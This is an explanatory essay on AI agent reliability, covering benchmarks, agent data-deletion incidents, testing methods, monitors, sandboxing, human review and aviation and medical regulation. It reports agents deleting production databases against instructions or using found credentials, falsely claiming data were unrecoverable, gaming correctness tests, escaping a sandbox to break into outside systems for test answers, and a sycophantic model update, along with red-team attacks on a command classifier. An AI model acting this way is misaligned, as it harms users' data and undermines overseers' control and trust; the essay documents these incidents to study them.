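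Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that people usually find easy but that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In the second, tau-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and changes their bookings, and it passes if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier group had found errors in the other 24.

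The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so those models' results varied between runs because of factors such as rounding rather than deliberate randomness. GPT-4o, an older model, reworded each task five times as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations such as "latest census pls". The researchers also changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and made tools fail at random.

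### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They kept safety separate because an average could hide the rare failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose steadily on both tau-bench and GAIA, but reliability rose only moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This may be because tau-bench's airline simulation offers a limited number of actions, while an agent searching the web can go wrong in many more ways.

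Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, meaning that agents often failed tasks they could solve on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can find more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is correct.

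Rewording the instructions had little effect on most of the leading models on tau-bench, but several still lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. An agent that interprets a question slightly differently may begin with a different web search, and each later step builds on its results. An ordinary program would reject a command it did not recognise, so the user would at least know to try again.

Almost all the models coped well with tool faults, but this test may have been too easy. The researchers introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published outline of the code, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore reach the agent as failures.

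Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, and Anthropic's Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Discrimination, the degree to which an agent reports lower confidence when it is wrong, improved somewhat on tau-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and it worsened in some of the newest models. Without good discrimination, a company cannot use an agent's stated confidence to decide which cases to send to an employee. On tau-bench, most models were still badly overconfident. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have gained accuracy by abstaining when their confidence was low, and the gain would have been modest.

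The newest models also broke rules much less often than older ones on tau-bench, where agents had to confirm customers' identities, make only the changes customers had authorised, charge and refund the correct amounts, and refuse to bend the airline's policies. Serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Would more capable models be enough?

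Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two sets of tasks cover a small part of what agents do. Each model used only one harness per set, and another harness might have produced quite different results. Which measures to use and how to combine them are matters of judgement. Testing at a temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in use, since the most accurate setting is sometimes higher.

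The safety results rely on GPT-4o to detect mistakes made by much newer models. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one changes a model's accuracy by almost four percentage points. The newest models in the study date from April and May 2026, so its scores may not describe agents released since then. These weaknesses make small differences between models uncertain, but they cast less doubt on the finding that consistency was low throughout.

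Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. A common objection is that reliability will follow from greater capability, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect agent, but answer that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

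Each side is partly right. By the formula, if an agent's accuracy (its overall success rate) is a, its outcome consistency over many runs is at least (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy this minimum is 0.96, so a very accurate agent has to be consistent. At 70% the minimum is 0.16, so the agent's consistency could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.

The objection is therefore stronger when the work stays the same. If better models raised the success rate on airline refunds from 90% to 99.9%, the chance of eight correct refunds in a row would rise from 43% to 99%. But companies that see this improvement will probably give agents harder work, where accuracy is lower and consistency can again vary widely.

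Consistency also matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants spread despite their unreliability because programmers could review each suggestion before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. For some work, such as suggesting ideas, people may prefer an agent that gives different results each time.

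### The same agent can be reliable for one user and not another

A score on GAIA or tau-bench also depends on the particular mix of tasks in the test. A user's own mix, with the frequency of each kind of task, is called an operational profile. Suppose a travel agent's software fails on 0.1% of new bookings and 10% of changes to existing ones. For someone whose requests are 95% new bookings, it fails about 0.6% of the time:

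    0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

For a colleague with the opposite mix, it fails about 9.5% of the time. If failures are independent, the first user has an 89% chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure, while the second has a 14% chance. A test with equal numbers of each kind of request would report a success rate of about 95%, which is too low for the first user and too high for the second.

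Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that any claim about reliability should specify the users and conditions it covers, because users differ in both what they ask and what they need. One may count an email in the wrong tone as a failure, while another may only care whether the facts are right. Zhao compares tests designed to find faults to driving lessons, in which an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres a learner finds hard. A driving examination, by contrast, is meant to show how the person will drive on ordinary roads. Most tests of language models are like the lessons in that they deliberately include difficult tasks, so their scores do not show how often a particular user will encounter a failure.

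Adams's IBM data already showed that the number of faults matters less than how often users trigger them. Zhao applies this idea to language models in a research plan, without new measurements of how much reliability differs between real users.

Zhao thinks the old meaning of reliability still applies to agents, even though the modelling is much harder. Rabanser and colleagues are more doubtful that the traditional definition can work for agents yet, because it requires a clear idea of failure, a known operational profile and stated operating conditions. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes failure harder to define, and it may encounter websites and instructions that nobody listed in advance. They therefore prefer to measure behaviour now while developing a formal definition.

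Which approach is more practical depends on the agent's job. An airline can estimate its mix of requests from past conversations, so it could make the kind of claim Zhao wants, but someone who gives an agent general access to a computer has no comparable record of requests.

Another difficulty, even for the airline, is that tasks may not be independent. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed a way to calculate the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. Their method assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They say it doesn't suit agents whose tasks affect each other through memory or tools. For example, if an agent saves a wrong note about a customer, it may mishandle every later request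 from that customer.

### Deleted data

In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents and found that controlled tests were common but evidence from sustained use was limited. Much of what the public knows about failures in use therefore comes from people describing their own accidents. These accounts can show how an agent fails but not how often, because nobody counts the runs where nothing went wrong.

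In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools, deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had told it not to touch anything because of a code freeze, a period when nobody may change a program. According to Vanlightly, who draws on Lemkin's posts, the agent then told him that the data were gone for good and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would be impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, but he might have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

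Rabanser and colleagues think that their tests could have given warning of this failure, for example by rewording the ban on deleting the database and checking whether the agent still obeyed it. Such a test would be worthwhile, but it might need many runs. If an agent broke the rule once in 1,000 runs, a test of five runs would miss the problem 99.5% of the time.

A second deletion, on 24 April 2026, is better documented because both the customer and the supplier described it. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a login problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

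The agent deleted the volume using an access token, a code that works like a password, which it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

People also noticed this failure quickly, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. But the next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the database by 27 April. The recovery came too late to prevent Saturday's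 disruption.

Part of the failure was repeatable, so Railway could find the weakness and correct it for everyone. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but if a program sent the same command directly, the deletion was immediate. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that direct deletions were immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab later announced in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident, that customers could now undo direct deletions for 48 hours too.

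The agent's part in the deletion is much harder to reproduce. Neither Crane nor Railway describes running the agent again from the same starting point, so nobody knows whether it would have deleted the volume once in two attempts or once in 10,000. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions the user had not requested. Crane treated this as a confession. The list shows that the agent's instructions included those rules, but it is weak evidence of why the agent broke them, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked.

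Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but admitted that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, the agent did the damage with permissions a person had unknowingly given it.

Similar reports continued through 2026. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude agent had deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described how William Baude of the University of Chicago lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, but the report doesn't mention anyone trying to reproduce the deletion.

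Lemkin, Crane and Baude recovered their data because another copy existed, not because the agent had limited the damage. Not everyone has recovered their data. In October an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

Accidents like these also get attention because a missing database is hard to overlook. Wrong answers can go unnoticed for years, as they did at the hospital in Staffordshire. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and an owner would have had little reason to doubt it. Invented court citations may be discovered only when a judge or an opposing lawyer looks them up. The most common violation on tau-bench, a wrong charge or refund, could be just as hard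 to notice, especially if the customer received too much.

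## Which testing and repair methods still work on agents

Engineers can measure how often an agent fails even if they cannot predict which run will go wrong. Most of the other methods that made ordinary software acceptable require more than a measurable failure rate, such as independent errors, actions that someone can undo, or a fault in one identifiable place.

### Counting clean runs

If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks and no run affects another, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, this limit is 0.1%. One failure in those runs would raise it to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

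This calculation works even if the agent gives different results on the same task. But the tasks must match real use in kind and proportion, and the runs must be independent. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks 30 times each, for 3,000 runs. If success depends mostly on the task, these runs provide little more information than 100 independent runs, and the limit is closer to 3%.

Runs are no longer independent when an agent keeps notes about customers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the "input" to a program with memory may be everything it has received since its last restart, so one run of such an agent might be weeks of work rather than a single request. Clearing the notes before each request removes this link between runs but makes the agent less useful.

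A run counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the tester's check catches half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. The count also restarts when the model, its prompt or its tools change, because the old runs came from, in effect, a different agent.

Shadow deployment is one way to collect realistic runs. The agent receives copies of real requests, but its actions don't affect users. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as a stage between simulation and release to a small group. Shadow deployment cannot show how users would have responded to the agent, so it suits single decisions better than long conversations.

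Statistical testing therefore still works for modest claims about a stable agent with a known job. It is much less practical where a failure could kill someone. To support a claim of one failure in a million tasks, testers would need to complete three million runs without a failure and check every result.

### Regression tests need many runs

A regression test of a deterministic program needs only one run before a change and one after it. But if an agent passes each of 500 tests 98% of the time, about ten will fail in every round, mostly different ones each time, even when nobody has changed anything. A new failure is then weak evidence that the latest change made the agent worse.

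A pass is weak evidence too. If a change raises the failure rate on one test from 1% to 10%, a single run will still pass nine times in ten. Running the test 29 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But the old version would also fail at least once in 29 runs about a quarter of the time, so the tester has to compare failure rates rather than look for any failure. A tester needs about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual significance level.

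The harness around the model is ordinary code, so regression tests work on it. If the harness should block refunds above £100, a test that requests a £101 refund will show whether the latest change broke that rule.

### Retries and votes

If an agent's errors are random, running it several times and taking the majority answer can remove many of them. With a 10% error rate and three independent runs, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

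    3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three runs always make the same errors, voting leaves the error rate at 10%. Voting among an agent's own runs therefore helps if the agent fails on 10% of attempts at every kind of request, but not if it always fails on one kind of request in ten.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often fail tasks they can solve on another attempt, so taking a majority vote over several runs should remove some errors. But voting helps only on tasks the agent usually gets right. If the agent succeeds on 30% of runs, a majority of three succeeds only about 22% of the time. Voting also requires comparing the answers, which is easy for a refund but hard when three agents have repaired the same program in different ways.

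Developers often use different models, hoping they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs shared failures, and language models do too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

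*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how much these shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.39 on the main test, which gives 2.2 votes. Adding more models like these could not raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

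The tests asked, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. This is less likely to explain the similar result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In most of these comparisons the vote did worse than the best single model:

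| Test | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| The same task, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a user had no reliable way to tell which one. Voting also can't recover a correct answer that no model gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. That percentage is uncertain because the count is small and an error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

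Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim with probability:

    p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each model errs 10% of the time (p) and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, both err together 3.7% of the time. Halving the correlation lowers this to about 2.4%, while halving each model's error rate lowers it to about 1.7%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 openly available models, using two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With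 the other method, that share rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For example, the tester asks a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. But if it answers yes only to the second question, its answers are consistent with each other, so the check misses the error. Consistent errors like this are also the ones that look most like knowledge.

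Having a second model check an agent's work is therefore a reasonable defence against random slips, but a poor one against misconceptions the two models share. Looking up an order in the database or redoing a sum on a calculator is a better check where possible, because neither depends on what language models learned from similar text.

### When a retry repeats the action

Gray's retries worked at Tandem partly because the system could undo an unfinished transaction before trying again. Agents often use outside services that don't guarantee this. For example, a service may send an agent's message to a customer, but the agent receives an error because the service's reply was lost. If the agent tries again, the customer gets the same message twice.

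*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated such faults in two office tasks: activating a customer's account and sending exactly one welcome message, and recording an invoice. At the highest level of faults, an agent that retried without checking duplicated an action in 72% of runs on the first task and 76% on the second. Both figures fell to 20% when the software around the agent first checked whether the action had already happened and attached a number that let the service recognise a repeat.

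The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had told the unprotected agent not to check. It also included only 25 runs of each kind. But a separate trial suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. An agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for one that also retried when necessary. For an action that cannot safely happen twice, stopping to ask may be better than trying again.

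### Repairing a model

To stop a hallucination or a wrong action, developers change the model's instructions, add a check outside the model, or train the model further, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

Changing the prompt takes little time or effort. It can clear up ambiguity in an instruction such as "resolve the issue", which doesn't specify what evidence the agent needs or when it should ask for approval. Barke and Murali propose tools that would search prompts for such gaps, and for contradictions, before the agent runs. But a prompt only makes some outputs more likely than others. The agents that deleted Lemkin's and Crane's data both had instructions that forbade it.

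A check outside the model can stop an action whatever the model outputs. If the check is a fixed rule, programmers can test and repair it like any other code. Many dangerous actions are too varied for a fixed rule, so developers also use trained classifiers, but repairing a classifier has side effects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that approves or blocks the commands of its coding agent. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version was a clear improvement overall. It caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

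Further training can change far more of a model's behavior than its developers intended. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, seemed to have weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery.

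OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, then restored the previous version of the model within days. Restoring an earlier version is the most dependable way to repair a model because people already know how that version behaves. However, it also discards the update's improvements and doesn't fix failures that the earlier version shares.

Developers can still use each failure to improve the next version. Barke and Murali suggest turning failures into new rules, checks and regression tests, after a person has reviewed them. This works best for failures that someone can describe as a rule, such as a missing confirmation step. If an agent gets one person's date of birth wrong, the developer learns little that would help with the next person's.

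### Proving what an agent cannot do

A proof might establish very low failure rates even if tests cannot. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed building AI systems from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that its chance of breaking the specification is below a stated limit. Such a proof would cover untested situations, including ones in which a capable system might behave differently than it did in tests.

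The usual objection to relying on proofs is that nobody has the specification or the world model for most of what people want from agents. Krentsel and colleagues give an example from their own field. An agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. Its version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The agent had found that the test values followed a predictable pattern, and its program regenerated them when asked. Nobody had thought to specify that the program must store the values, so a proof based on the same requirements and the same predictable values would also have succeeded.

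People often discover a requirement only after seeing a result they don't want. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a manager may realise large refunds need approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund. The environment also changes, so a world model that was accurate last year may no longer be. They conclude that in open, changing settings nobody can certify that the requirements and the world model are complete.

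They make an exception for problems with clear limits. If a small circuit only has to add two 8-bit numbers, there are 65,536 possible pairs, and a proof can cover everything that matters. The objection is therefore strong against proving that an agent will handle someone's email well, but weak against proving something narrower.

Barke and Murali aim for narrower guarantees by specifying the tools and permissions around the model. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds. The rules might require that the order exists, the shop has received the returned item, the refund is no more than the price, and the customer has confirmed the request. Before deployment, an analysis can search for any sequence of steps that reaches the refund without meeting these conditions. While the agent runs, a monitor records which conditions have been met. In their example, the agent tries to refund $127 for an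 item the customer has not sent back. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

This approach suits unpredictable agents because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. If every refund must pass through the monitor, and the monitor is correct, nothing the model outputs can cause a refund before the shop has its item back, even if the model hallucinates or makes a wrong plan. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will be helpful, or even that it will ever pay a refund that is due.

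The rules also depend on accurate facts. A database can show whether an item has arrived, but if a rule for a cooking agent depends on whether food is rotten, a fallible model may have to decide. Two monitors may also disagree about the same run because they record its events differently. Barke and Murali offer a research agenda but no measurements, so it is not yet known how much of an agent's work such rules can cover. Payments, deletions and access to records look like good candidates because businesses already have rules for them.

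### Limiting access and undoing damage

A simpler safeguard is to give the agent no more access than its task requires. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could do so only because it found an access token. Krentsel and colleagues recommend refusing all access by default and running agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability.

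Testers also have to check that the isolation works. In July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test escaped its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internet. It then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems through a misconfigured environment, although the models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Krentsel and colleagues attribute these incidents partly to testers who assumed isolation without verifying it.

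When an agent must have access, the ability to undo its actions limits the harm. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly. The earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. If an agent publishes a customer's medical history, for example, deleting the page doesn't undo the disclosure to people who have already read it.

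Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in the safest class, which is meant for tools that only read information, and 115 in the class for tools whose effects are hardest to undo. These labels are drafts written with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter, so the true number of hard-to-undo tools could be higher.

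Even a successful undo can destroy someone else's work. In one experiment, an agent changed a file and another person then added to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's addition. Comparing and merging the versions removed the mistake and kept the addition when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for a person to resolve.

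Developers have to plan how to undo an agent's actions before the agent takes them. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes that every tool have three parts: one that saves whatever a reversal would need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, would first save a complete copy. External emails and payments can't be reversed, so the system holds them back until other agents whose work might conflict with them have finished. Such designs are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to undo decisions based on a bad record was the rarest of the capabilities it examined.

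### How well people catch errors

The usual safeguard for actions that can't be undone is to ask a person first. Companies also rely on people to judge agents' finished work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

To test how well people review individual commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

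Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. People might do better with more at stake, though in real use Claude Code users approve 97% of such requests. Most of those are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous ones get through.

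Human review would have added little to the classifier in this experiment. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. People and classifiers, like pairs of models, seem to miss some of the same things.

A different weakness of reviewing finished work is that people can feel confident and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily spotted faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display of the task's requirements and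 the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

These experiments mostly use artificial tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in their ordinary work. A bookkeeper who knows a client's accounts may notice a wrong figure that a paid tester would miss. Still, the experiments consistently show that people respond well to visible failures, which matters for agents because their worst errors often look like success.

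How companies ask for review probably matters as much as whether they do. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. A plan gives a person something to think about, and it comes up less often. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 20 of them can't be undone, asking about only those 20 would keep the reviewer well below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers did worst. This approach depends on classifying the actions correctly, which Waghmare and Sufi found difficult even with time to study each tool.

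Another option is to make the reviewer form an opinion before seeing the machine's. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a sentencing system that requires judges to enter their reasoning before it reveals a risk score. If the score conflicts with that reasoning, the judge has to reconcile them. This makes the human check more independent, but it takes about as long as doing the work without the machine, so few companies are likely to choose it for routine tasks.

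## 2023 to 2026: what regulators and professions in high-stakes fields allow

Aviation regulators ask for evidence about a program before it is used in flight. Courts don't ask for evidence about the software a lawyer uses, but they punish lawyers who sign filings that cite invented cases. Medicine combines the two approaches.

### Aircraft: models that stop learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. It distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed once in service, from "learning" models, which continue to change. A company may use data collected in flight to train a better version of a learned model, but the new version must go through safety assurance before it replaces the old one. The FAA treated models that learn in service as a research topic and expected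 them to remain one for more than three years.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also started with frozen models. Three engineers from aerospace companies, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the model must run in the environment its developers validated. If the developers change the hardware or software, they have to work out which evidence to collect again. This is a sensible precaution, since different processors can round numbers differently.

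Freezing a model makes its behaviour repeatable but doesn't explain it. Under the aviation standard DO-178, developers link each requirement to the code that carries it out. A neural network, a function whose weights come from training, has no line of code for each requirement. The FAA describes these links as "broken". Counting how much of the program the tests have exercised doesn't help either. Every input passes through the whole network, so one test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Developers have to rely on other evidence:

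| Question | Ordinary code | Frozen neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this behaviour come from? | A requirement and the code written for it | The training data and the records of the training run |
| Have the developers tested enough? | Tests cover every requirement and the necessary parts of the code | Separate test data cover the conditions in which the model will work |
| Is the installed program the approved one? | It matches the approved version | It matches the approved version, and performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in training |

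EASA calls the new process learning assurance. EASA says developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. They must also define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as altitude and weather. These conditions partly replace the missing links to requirements, because assessors can at least check that the model is being used in conditions its developers tested.

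The two regulators disagree about how much this process proves. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks a draft international standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants evidence of the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how far a small change in the input alters the result. This partly reverses aviation's older practice of judging software mainly by how it was developed. Judging the finished product makes sense when testers can measure a model's errors, but testing still cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that the most critical systems need.

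An average error can also hide a dangerous weakness. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. If it detected 99% of emergencies among 95% of pilots but only 70% among the other 5%, its overall detection rate would be 97.55%, yet it would miss 30% of emergencies in the smaller group. The designer must show that the system works for all pilots.

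Collins Aerospace chose an easy first case, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. A conventional algorithm can do the same job with more computing, so engineers can check the network's answers against it. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is rated level D, a low level of criticality. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on how such evidence could satisfy existing regulations (Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include a Collins engineer). An agent that handles email has no comparable algorithm to check it against and no clear limit on the situations it may meet.

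The rules are much tighter for more dangerous functions. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially exclude learned components from levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The draft standard covers only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but the web page of the European working group helping to write it, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes that certification methods need significant advances.

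One way around the limits is to run a simpler system alongside the model and have it take over when the model's output leaves a safe range. The FAA asks why the simpler system shouldn't be the main one if it can guarantee safety. A possible answer is that it is less useful. For example, if it only held the aircraft's current altitude, the flight might burn more fuel. The designer would still have to prove that switching to the backup is always safe.

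Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has begun to address more ambitious uses of AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people or works under their supervision. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal leaves generative AI, which produces text or images, for later. A further concept paper in June 2026 explored operations with no human user present. According to a commentary on that paper, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it cautiously opens the way for ready-made language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. Neither the proposal nor the concept paper is binding law yet.

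Both systems require technical evidence even when a person is responsible. The FAA avoids calling AI a copilot because the term could suggest that software can be held responsible for its actions. When a machine takes over a pilot's task, responsibility shifts towards the machine's designer. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, users remain accountable for the operation as long as they can oversee and override the system, but EASA (2026) warned aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Aviation therefore relies first on repeatable behaviour and measured performance, with a responsible person as a further safeguard.

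### Medicine: approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some future changes to AI medical devices in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

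Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its maker plans to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, and promises to release a new version only if it detects at least 95% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than before. The new version can give different answers on some scans as long as it meets the agreed standard on a suitable test, so this rule depends more on a measured error rate than on unchanged behaviour.

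The test has to stay independent of the training, though. Suppose an update that is no better than the old version has a 5% chance of appearing better on a particular set of scans. If the maker tests 20 such updates with independent results, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear better. That update would have appeared better only by chance, so the maker needs fresh scans to confirm any apparent improvement.

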